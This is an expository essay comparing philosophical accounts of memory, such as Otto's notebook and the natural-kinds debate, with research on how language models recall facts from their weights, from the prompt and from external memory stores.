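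In a talk, *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, Najenson concludes more broadly that having several memory systems is no reason to reject memory as a unified category. This succeeds as a reply to Michaelian, at least for skills. It is less convincing for simple reflexes such as blinking at a tone, which still seem fully explainable in terms of neurons. A positive case for a general kind would also need findings that hold for both skills and recollections. Both store information, which is a start, but so do many things that nobody calls memory.

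Even declarative memory, the grouping that passed Michaelian's test, is disputed. Springle and Goldwasser (2026), in *Mental Kinds as Human Kinds*, argue that it is a constructed category, of the same broad type as mental disorders such as schizophrenia. The category could still support predictions, as the category of marriage does.

### Otto's notebook

The argument about notebooks began in 1998 with an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address before going. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the same role for him as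 Inga's memory did for her.

They counted only some written records. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, lists three conditions: a person must have the record reliably at hand and typically use it, trust it more or less automatically, and be able to get at it easily. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book in someone's home library does not. Google on a phone also fails, because people don't trust search results as automatically as their own memories.

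One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark replies that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. That description adds a needless step to the explanation of what she does, and he thinks it does the same for Otto, who reaches for the notebook without thinking about it.

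Clark and Chalmers also claimed that a notion of belief wide enough to include Otto's would be closer to a natural kind and more useful in explanations. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, answers this with a dilemma he first put forward in 2004. If Clark and Chalmers describe memory in the detail that psychologists use, notebooks don't count as memory. If they describe it loosely enough to include notebooks, the category explains very little.

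Rupert based the detailed description on well-known experiments. In one type, people learn pairs of names, such as husbands and their wives. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. These take longer to learn than the first list because memories of the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes the new pairs in a notebook doesn't have this problem and can look up a husband's new wife correctly at the first attempt.

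Human memory also has strengths that notebooks lack. This matters because a defender of Otto might say that the two systems differ only when one of them malfunctions, as in this interference between old and new learning. People who make up their own sentence to connect "cow" and "ball" later recall the pair better than people who read a sentence written by the experimenter. When people can look the pair up in a notebook, it shouldn't matter who wrote the sentence.

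Rupert argued that people can avoid these effects when they use a notebook, but not when they rely on their brains. A careless owner could still leave both lists of couples in the notebook and read from the wrong one, and Rupert allowed that someone could design records that behave like human memory in such ways. A psychologist who knows only that someone "remembers" the couples therefore can't predict whether learning the second list will be slow.

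The loose description has a different problem. If remembering something only requires some kind of access to it, Otto remembers the number of every stranger in the telephone directory, as long as he can ring the operator. Clark and Chalmers considered a further condition, that the person must have consciously accepted the information in the past. This rules out the strangers' numbers, but it also gives a special role to what happens inside Otto's head, which they had set out to avoid.

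In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark defends his view against Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who had raised a similar objection in 2001. They pointed to regularities in human memory, such as the tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, and put the chance of finding interesting regularities across people using photo albums, notepads and the like at "slim to none". Clark answers that nobody can know this without empirical research. He argues that scientists often find unity among things with different underlying mechanisms, and that storing, transforming and retrieving information might be the right level at which to look for it.

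He also suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from processes involving a notebook. Even if no single science covers them all, he thinks people can study them together, much as they study the different things that affect the sound of a home audio system.

With the audio comparison, Clark concedes that what inner and outer processes share may be "far less than we would require of any natural or scientific kind", and he doesn't mind. The comparison is a good reason to let researchers study Otto and his notebook as one system, but it gives them no reason to expect that what they learn about Inga's memory will be true of Otto's.

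Others who defend a coarser kind appeal to imaginary cases. Michael Wheeler describes a person who stores and retrieves information without the usual human patterns, and predicts that psychologists would still call this memory. Mark Sprevak uses Martians whose psychology differs from ours in detail to make a similar point about mental states in general. Rupert replies that "memory" would be a convenient word in such cases because the behaviour is similar, but that convenience doesn't make the word the name of a kind. People can speak of "Bell Labs research" without supposing that everything invented at Bell Labs has some deep feature in common.

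Rupert proposes a test he calls "tweak and extend". Scientists often begin with a model of one simple case, then adjust its settings or add a term so that it covers another. If they can do this across a range of cases, the models overlap and the cases belong to a general kind, but a case that needs an entirely different model falls outside that kind. He bets that human memory would fail this test. As anecdotal support, he mentions a large memory conference in 2011 at which, as far as he could tell, none of the hundreds of scientists presented work on memory in general.

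This test avoids the main difficulty with Michaelian's because systems made of different materials can fit the same model. Rupert's example is locating a sound using the distance between two receptors, which could be a person's ears or a robot's sensors. The description is fairly detailed but still applies to both.

Clark and Rupert both think that human memory may well be a mixture of unlike processes. Clark concludes that adding a notebook would not make the mixture any worse, while Rupert thinks there is probably no general kind that the notebook could belong to.

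### Three useful categories, or one hypothesis

Pöyhönen doubts that anyone has to choose a single correct category. He compares three categories that researchers already use and argues that each supports its own predictions because real causes make its typical features occur together.

Memory in the brain is the most familiar case. A researcher who knows which neural processes support spatial memory, for example, can predict how damage to the hippocampus will affect someone's ability to find their way around.

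Another is memory shared between partners, which psychologists call transactive memory. When a couple tries to recall something from long ago, each may supply a detail that prompts the other, until one of them remembers it. Psychologists study the couple as a unit, and knowing how partners prompt each other helps predict when they will remember more together than they would alone.

The last is memory in written and other external records, which the psychologist Merlin Donald calls exograms. They range from clay tablets to electronic databases. People can keep them permanently and revise them repeatedly, which Donald thinks made cumulative culture possible. He also argues that using them changes how the brain works, so the person and the records form one system.

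Pöyhönen agrees with Craver that people's purposes help determine where a mechanism begins and ends. He thinks this is especially true of memory, because brains have evolved to rely on dependable features of their surroundings, which leaves no obvious boundary between the two. On this view, how researchers draw the categories depends a good deal on convention. He accepts this because he thinks a category can support reliable predictions without being one of the basic divisions of reality.

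His argument supports three narrower labels better than it supports the single label "memory". Each category allows predictions about its own members, but he gives no example of a finding that applies to all three. Knowing how hippocampal damage affects navigation, for example, does little to help predict which couples will prompt each other's memories well.

Such a finding could still turn up. David Colaço, a philosopher of science, proposes in *What Counts as a Memory?* (2022) that researchers treat a broad definition of memory as a hypothesis. They would group different cases provisionally, predict that what they found in some will hold for others, and check. If they find new similarities, they have reason to keep the definition, and if they find none, they should drop it.

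The spacing effect shows how such a check might work. People retain more from practice spread over several days than from the same amount in one session. Sea snails, whose nervous systems are far simpler, also retain what they learn for longer when their training is spread out. This is some evidence for a category that covers both people and sea snails. But Otto gains nothing by copying the same address into his notebook once a day for a week, so the effect doesn't support a category that also includes notebooks.

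## Recall from weights and recall from context

Colaço's kind of check is easier to do on language models than on people or sea snails, because researchers can read and change every number inside a model. They have compared recall of facts stored in the weights during training, as in the weights assistant, with recall of facts in the prompt, as in the context assistant.

### From a name to an attribute

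A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector twice. Attention first adds information from other tokens. A feed-forward network, also called an MLP, then adds information that depends only on the token's own vector and the trained weights.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found three steps:

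1. Early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. For "Iron Man", the words closest to this vector included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark".
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads, the units within a layer that each make their own comparison between tokens, use the relation to pick out the right attribute from the subject's vector.

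To test this, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking its access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does. They saw the third step in about 70% of predictions, so recall usually works this way, but not always.

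### A memory made from one matrix

Researchers often describe feed-forward layers as storing key-value associations. A key is a vector for a cue, such as a name, and a value is a vector for what the cue should bring back. The simplest memory of this kind is a single matrix (a grid of numbers) with one term for each association:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

Each term is an outer product, the grid you get by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) credits this design to Teuvo Kohonen, who published it in 1972. Looking something up means multiplying the matrix by a query vector *q*:

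*Wq* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + … + *v*ₙ(*k*ₙ·*q*)

The dot product *k*·*q* measures how well a key matches the query, so the result blends all the values and gives the most weight to those whose keys match best.

Suppose a matrix has to store people's allergies, and each key has only two numbers. Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). Each value has one number for almonds, one for milk and one for eggs. Ana is allergic to almonds and Ben to milk, and the matrix stores both perfectly because their keys have nothing in common. Then Cara and Dan join, with the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both are allergic to eggs. Their keys partly match Ana's, so a query for Ana now brings back eggs as well:

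| People in the matrix | Almonds | Milk | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben and Cara | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

With all four people in the matrix, eggs get the highest score for Ana, which is wrong, although nobody touched her entry.

Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so far more keys fit before they interfere. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) measured how many associations small trained memories could hold at 99% accuracy. This capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, both for a single matrix and for a feed-forward layer.

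A feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first compares the token's vector with a key for each of the layer's neurons. A simple function weakens or removes the poor matches, and the second matrix adds up the values of the neurons that remain active. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with the token "Jordan". Once attention has added the first name "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan", a neuron can respond to the combination and add "plays basketball".

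### Locating and editing facts

Much of this picture comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They then added noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model's answer wrong, and restored one internal value at a time from the run without noise. This is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another to see whether the output changes.

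Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers at that token had a much larger effect than attention did.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. In the matrix for Ana and Ben, you can change Ana's allergy to eggs by moving a single 1. Their method, ROME, does something similar in a real feed-forward layer by adding one outer product that makes the subject's key return a new value and disturbs the other associations as little as possible. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

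A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but not that the layer held the original fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME worked well in every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

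A later explanation is that facts don't have a single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers, and gave the layers in between the values from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had a backup route through a different, usually deeper set. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a step the model has to go through, wherever the fact is.

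How models recall facts from their weights also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that early feed-forward layers are important for recall in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than early feed-forward layers.

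This is hard to reconcile with *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which reports individual feed-forward neurons in a larger Qwen model that seem to stand for particular people and places. Reversing the output of one such neuron removed most of the model's recall about Barack Obama but left its recall about Donald Trump almost intact. The method worked for 131 of 200 well-known subjects. The researchers also replaced a subject's name with "X" and activated that subject's neuron. On questions the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was then among its top five guesses 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron. The evidence was weaker in the other six models.

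The two results may be compatible if attention and feed-forward layers handle different parts of recalling a fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this division in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring only the first layer's attention gave a recovery score of 0.24, and restoring only the next eight feed-forward layers gave 0.78. Restoring both gave 0.94, probably because the feed-forward layers look up a fact using what attention has already added to the subject's vector.

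None of this overturns the idea that feed-forward layers store facts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the evidence for it as strong. But "recall from weights" now seems to cover several routes, which vary from model to model and sometimes from fact to fact.

### Looking back through the prompt

Attention also compares a query with keys, but it makes its keys and values from the prompt. Each token gets a key and a value, which stay in the cache. The newest token produces a query, and each attention head compares it with every key. Softmax then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The head returns the weighted average of the values.

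Suppose the same keys and values for the four allergies are now in a cache, and the query is (10, 0), which points towards Ana's key. Ana's entry scores 10, Dan's 8, Cara's 6 and Ben's 0. After softmax, almonds have a weight of 0.87 and eggs 0.13, so the answer is right. The matrix got it wrong because it added Cara's partial match to Dan's, and together they outweighed Ana's. Softmax exaggerates the best match's lead, which is possible because the cache keeps each entry separate.

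Some attention heads specialise in copying. Olsson and colleagues identified one kind, induction heads, in 2022, according to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a prompt contains "Doctor Okafor" and later "Doctor" again, an induction head helps to predict "Okafor". An earlier head marks each token with the one before it, so the entry for "Okafor" records that it followed "Doctor". When "Doctor" appears again, the induction head finds that entry and copies its token.

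Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy requested information from a long text. Researchers find them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asking the model about it. A head counts as a retrieval head if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model writes next. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2024, averaged over many examples and got a fixed list of heads for each model.

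Lin and colleagues found that the list of copying heads changes from one token to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads did the copying at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. On average, only 28% of the heads active in either of two consecutive steps were active in both. Switching off the heads that were copying at each step reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from the fixed list. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen heads that had just found the answer. Other heads took over part of the copying, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero with 20 heads off.

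Recall from context can also involve more than one procedure within a single task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several number sequences that were cut into labelled pieces and mixed together. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that sequence. It used the label to predict the first item, but predicted later items from the item before, mostly without using the label. The circuits for the first and second items were completely distinct, and the model learned to continue a sequence well before it learned to restart one. A language model learning to translate from examples showed a similar gap between the first word and the second.

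### When the state has a fixed size

A recurrent model cannot look back at separate entries. In the simplest form of linear attention, which is recurrent, the running state is the matrix *W* from the allergy example, except that the model adds the terms while it reads instead of during training. It would therefore make the same mistake about Ana after reading about all four people.

Better rules for updating the state can reduce such mistakes, but no rule can remove the limit on exact copying. A state of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* different forms. If two prompts leave it in the same form, the model can't tell them apart afterwards. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state can guarantee an exact copy of at most *b*/15.6 random tokens. Ordinary text is easier to copy than a long list of serial numbers because much more of it is predictable. An attention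 model handles such a list by letting its cache grow. The same limit applies to state-space models such as Mamba, which also carry a fixed-size state forward.

The limit applies only to these models' recall of text in the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME, a method for editing stored facts, to Mamba's weights by treating its matrices as associative memories, as Meng and colleagues had done with GPT. Mamba and transformers are therefore more alike in how they store facts from training than in how they retain text from the prompt.

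### The same facts by both routes

In the most direct comparison of the two routes, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts both ways. In one condition they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the facts, then asked questions without showing it the facts again. In the other they left the weights unchanged and put the whole training set in the prompt, or an eighth of it for the largest sets. They used fictional people and nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand, and they scored it by which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

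One dataset came from earlier work on the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when asked who or what B is. The dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right almost every time when the facts were in its prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning on them.

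Scoring near zero is worse than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time with four names to choose from. The training set included other celebrities whose names sometimes came last, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen in that position. The score therefore reflects a misleading habit as well as a failure to retrieve the fact, and the gap was smaller in the other tests:

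| Test | Facts in the prompt | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near perfect | Near zero | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | Better than plain fine-tuning | Weaker | Strong improvement |
| Syllogisms | Much better than plain fine-tuning | Somewhat above chance | Better still |
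| Reversals and deductions in a large body of linked facts | Moderately better than plain fine-tuning | Above chance | Often better than the prompt |
| Categories with only one known fact | Little better than plain fine-tuning | Poor | Still difficult |

The linked facts covered 110 categories of real animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words and spread over 2,200 short articles. Here plain fine-tuning did produce some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model could reach the answer through related facts, without reversing anything. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and could use that association to get to "eagles are a type of bird".

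To get the added inferences in the last column, the researchers asked a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to draw conclusions from a document with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. They then added the results to the fine-tuning data. This is a practical fix, but it uses recall from context to write better training data. The reversed facts are now in the training text, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning has become better at reversing facts.

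The main experiments used only one model, and the nonsense words may have made its task harder. In a preliminary test, the model did worse with information in the prompt when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. Lampinen and colleagues consider it reasonable to extend their results to other models because earlier studies had found both the reversal failure after fine-tuning and the success with information in the prompt in several models.

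### Why a trained fact runs one way

The matrix memory suggests one reason for the reversal curse. Multiplying *W* by Ana's key returns almonds. Going from almonds back to Ana with the same matrix requires swapping its rows and columns first, which a feed-forward layer doesn't do. When both words are in the prompt, they remain in the cache, and attention can start from either one.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had overcome the curse. This training hides parts of a sentence, including the name at the start, and has the model fill them in. It raised accuracy on reversed celebrity questions to 86% in one model and 45% in another. When the training never hid the name at the start, accuracy fell to zero. The internal values for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal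 values) found no consistent link between them. The models seemed to have stored the two directions as separate facts. However, the probe could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear link is still possible.

Transformers can store facts in their weights without the reversal curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person and relation its own symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. Standard transformers then learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, and usually ranked the right answer first or close to it. Wang and Sun think ordinary models fail because they recognise a person in their lower layers but produce the person's name in their upper layers, and training doesn't connect the two representations.

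A model's recall of a trained fact can also depend on the wording of the prompt, even when the direction stays the same. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both completed that sentence almost perfectly, but when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", one copy got 0% right and the other 98%.

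The two copies differed only in their earlier training on other countries, which the successful copy had seen in five formats and the unsuccessful copy only as statements. Training the unsuccessful copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help. But it could retrieve 96% of them when the researchers replaced one internal vector, just before the answer, with the vector that the full sentence produces. The facts were already in its weights, but it couldn't retrieve them from that prompt. Earlier training helped considerably even when the capitals in it were wrong, which suggests that a model can learn how to retrieve facts separately from the facts themselves.

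### When the routes compete or combine

In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared recall from context with recall from weights in four small models. They gave each model 50 examples in the prompt, updated its weights on the same examples, or did both. Models recalled every fact from the prompt, but at most 5% from the updated weights. O'Neill and colleagues achieved far higher recall from weights by training on varied text, so the low figure reflects the brief update more than a limit on what weights can hold.

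Combining examples in the prompt with weight updates worked best on a task that required the model to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them, following a rule it had to work out from the examples. The smallest Qwen model got 26% right from the prompt alone, 39% from 20 steps of weight updates alone, and 88% with both. Yet the combination could harm simple recall. In a small Llama model, the same 20 steps of training lowered recall of facts that were still in the prompt from 100% to 19%. Neurons associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and neurons associated with the arithmetic were more active after the weight update. Both groups were active in every condition, so these measurements show a difference in degree, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the two routes use distinct sets of neurons.

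The routes can also give conflicting answers. If a prompt contains a false statement, a model may repeat it or answer from its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that models are more likely to give the memorised answer when the subject is common in their training data, and that rewording the question can change which answer they give.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, could push models toward copying from the prompt or recalling from their weights by adding a vector to their internal values. They calculated the vector from the difference between prompts with relevant and irrelevant statements. A small push made a model copy from the prompt, and it worked at several places in the text. Making the model ignore a convincing false statement and use its weights took a push ten times as large, which worked only at the word that gave the false answer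 and made the model's writing less fluent. With this larger push, a Gemma model went from almost no correct answers to 66% on one set of questions. So a method for controlling one route can't simply be reversed to control the other.

Some questions require recall from both context and weights. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model must infer from the prompt that it should name a country, then retrieve "Greece" from its weights. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on invented facts of this kind. The models learned the facts but scored near zero when the prompt consisted only of such pairs. After fine-tuning on pairs for half the subjects, they could answer for the other half too. They had already learned those facts, and fine-tuning taught them to infer from the examples which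 fact to retrieve.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how this can happen in a one-layer transformer with a hand-built feed-forward memory. Attention adds the vectors for the subjects and answers in the examples, with the same weight on both members of a pair. The feed-forward memory takes this sum as its query and returns the relation, such as nationality. The model writes the relation down, then uses it with the new subject to retrieve the answer. An induction head wouldn't help because the answer isn't in the prompt. The memory also needs three neurons for each subject and answer, so that it can supply whichever of the subject, relation or answer is missing, which means that recalling a subject from its answer takes a separate entry even in a hand-built memory.

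### One formula for both routes

A single formula covers feed-forward layers, attention and the simplest recurrent state:

output = *f*(*k*₁·*q*) *v*₁ + *f*(*k*₂·*q*) *v*₂ + … + *f*(*k*ₙ·*q*) *v*ₙ

They differ in where the keys and values come from, and in what the function *f* does with each match.

| | Source of the keys and values | What *f* does | When there are more facts |
|---|---|---|---|
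| Feed-forward layer | Training | Adjusts each match separately | They share a fixed set of weights |
| Attention | Tokens in the prompt | Makes the matches compete | The cache gets bigger |
| Simple recurrent state | Tokens in the prompt | Leaves each match as it is | They share a fixed block of numbers |

Rupert's "tweak and extend" test supports grouping the two routes together, because small adjustments to the formula turn a model of one into a model of the other. The formula also supports the prediction that similar keys will interfere with one another in both routes. There is some evidence of this for each. Lampinen and colleagues shortened their longest prompts partly because models began to confuse the facts in them. Wang and Sun found that a model designed to overcome the reversal curse did worse as more people shared a first or last name.

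But fitting the formula is weak evidence by itself. Meng and colleagues point out that any matrix can serve as a store of keys and values, so researchers could describe almost any part of a network this way. They also warn that the keys in their feed-forward memory are unrelated to the keys in attention. The formula also doesn't cleanly separate recall from weights and recall from context. A recurrent state gets its facts from the prompt, as attention does, but mixes them together in a fixed space, as a feed-forward layer does. Researchers might group it with the weights to predict interference, or with the cache to find out whether the model can use something the user has just said.

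The formula also describes a single lookup, whereas recalling a fact takes several. In the process Geva and colleagues found, a model that recalls a fact from its weights still needs attention to read out the attribute, so damage to attention could affect both routes. The reversal curse and the dependence on phrasing arise from how training writes facts into the weights and which queries a prompt produces. The formula can't predict either problem because it takes the keys, values and query as given.

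## Recall from files, databases and notes

A model's context disappears when the conversation ends, so an assistant that must retrieve a note of a user's allergy a month later usually keeps that note in an external store.

### How a note gets back into the prompt

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe agent memory as a loop of forming memories, revising them and retrieving them. In the file assistant, the loop could run like this:

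1. After a conversation, the scaffold writes an entry. This might be the raw text, a summary, or a fact that a model extracts from the text, such as "User is allergic to almonds".
2. The scaffold compares the entry with similar older ones, and adds it, merges it or replaces something.
3. Software indexes the entry so that it can find it again. It may list the words in it, or compute an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
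4. When the user asks a question, software scores the entries against it and picks the best few, often five.
5. The scaffold pastes those entries into the prompt, and the model answers.

The type of index affects what a system can recall, because people rarely phrase a question the way they phrased the fact. If the entry is "Marzipan gave me hives" and the question is "Which nut am I allergic to?", a search for shared words won't find the entry, but a search by embedding might.

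Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of writing memory entries with three ways of searching them, and tested each combination on 1,540 questions about long conversations. On average, 57% of answers were correct with keyword search and 73% with embedding search. Pooling the results of both and having a model rerank them raised this to 77%. The type of entry mattered less. Raw excerpts did best with the two better search methods, by up to 8 points, although they were stored without using a model to write them. With keyword search, summaries did best, and the gap between the best and worst types of entry was 13 points. The study used only one model and one set of conversations.

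Embedding search closely resembles the lookup formula that covers feed-forward layers and attention. The entries' embeddings are the keys, the question's embedding is the query, and the function *f* keeps only the five best matches. Similar entries therefore compete with one another, as similar keys do inside a model. But the values are pieces of text that the model still has to read, whereas a lookup inside the model returns a vector that the next layer can use directly.

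### Documents, scratchpads and lasting notes

Systems use external stores in at least three ways:

| | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Usually people, beforehand | Until someone changes the collection | A list of foods that contain almonds |
| Scratchpad | The model, during a task | Usually until the task ends | "Checked two of five recipes. The first contains almond flour." |
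| Notes kept across sessions | The model or scaffold, from its own experience | Until someone deletes or replaces them | "User is allergic to almonds" |

Document retrieval is better known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to *Learning to Remember*, the original 2020 version fetched passages from Wikipedia. A scratchpad serves a different purpose, letting an agent resume an interrupted job. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) give the example of coding agents that save drafts and workspace state so they don't have to reconstruct them.

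The three uses overlap. Hu and colleagues note that RAG researchers and agent-memory researchers both count some of the same systems, such as HippoRAG, as part of their field. They also say that short-term and long-term memory result from when a system writes and retrieves information, so one file could serve as both a scratchpad and lasting notes.

### Where recall from a store fails

Recall from a store can fail because the fact was never written down, the search returned the wrong entry, the model didn't use the right one, or the entry was out of date. Document collections are most prone to bad searches and outdated passages. A scratchpad is often short enough to include whole in the prompt, so the main risks are that the model never records a step or doesn't use it later. Notes kept across sessions can fail in all four ways.

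A system that writes notes can easily miss facts that users mention in passing. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations. It could answer questions about 98% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but only 31% of those that came up incidentally, for example in an email the user wanted help with. Poor note-taking can't explain the whole drop, because Claude 4.6 Sonnet reached only 49% on the incidental preferences even with every conversation in its context.

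Sometimes the store contains the answer but the search misses it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the system fetched a vaguer entry saying that she writes "during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of "no".

Feng and colleagues tested whether systems use what they remember. For each of 1,000 preferences, they asked about the preference directly and also set a task in which it should affect the answer. In their example, an assistant has stored a user's peanut allergy but recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. With the conversations in its context, GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, acted on only 16% of the preferences it could recall. With Mem0 it acted on 55%, and the best of the 16 systems acted on about two thirds.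 Results were worst for preferences about health and therapy.

Some of these failures may have happened because a search missed the entry, not because the model ignored it. A request for a Thai dish has less in common with an allergy note than a question about allergies does, so a search could find the note for the question and miss it for the request. That explanation doesn't apply to systems that had the whole conversation in context.

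Outdated entries can cause errors even when the search also finds the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When one statement had the latest fact and the others were unrelated, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing an unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut the older model's accuracy to 45% and the newer one's to 88%, and every new error repeated the outdated fact.

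Recall from the weights may have contributed to this. The "latest" facts were often false in the real world, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated ones were often true. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an old note from the effect of knowledge the model already had.

Updating notes can also damage them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when they had to merge those records into general lessons. *STALE* (2026) reports that models may recognise that an entry is out of date and still not apply the new information.

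Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, estimated how common the different failures are. They examined 467 wrong answers from a small model with a store of notes about conversations and images, and replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version to see whether that fixed the answer. Of the 394 errors they could trace, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. Yuan and colleagues found far more failures in retrieval than in use, but they counted facts missing from the store as retrieval failures.

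Bad entries are hard to spot from the answer alone. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a note labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks for frangipani photos, the assistant returns the wallflower photo and can cite its note as evidence.

### When a stored entry becomes context

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for how an external store affects a model's output. In simplified form, it is:

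output = model(current input + entries fetched from the store)

The plus sign usually means that the scaffold joins the pieces of text into one prompt. The model has no separate channel for reading the store, so it processes "User is allergic to almonds" the same way whether the sentence came from a database or the user just typed it.

Zhang and colleagues call this the "dual identity" problem of retrieved documents. Their survey classifies memory as external if an answer depends on something a search returned and can cite it. It classifies memory as contextual if the model can use the information only while it is in the prompt and the answer depends on its position there. A retrieved passage can meet both criteria, so they recommend measuring separately whether the search found the right passage, whether the answer is faithful to it, and whether moving the passage to the beginning, middle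 or end of the prompt affects the result.

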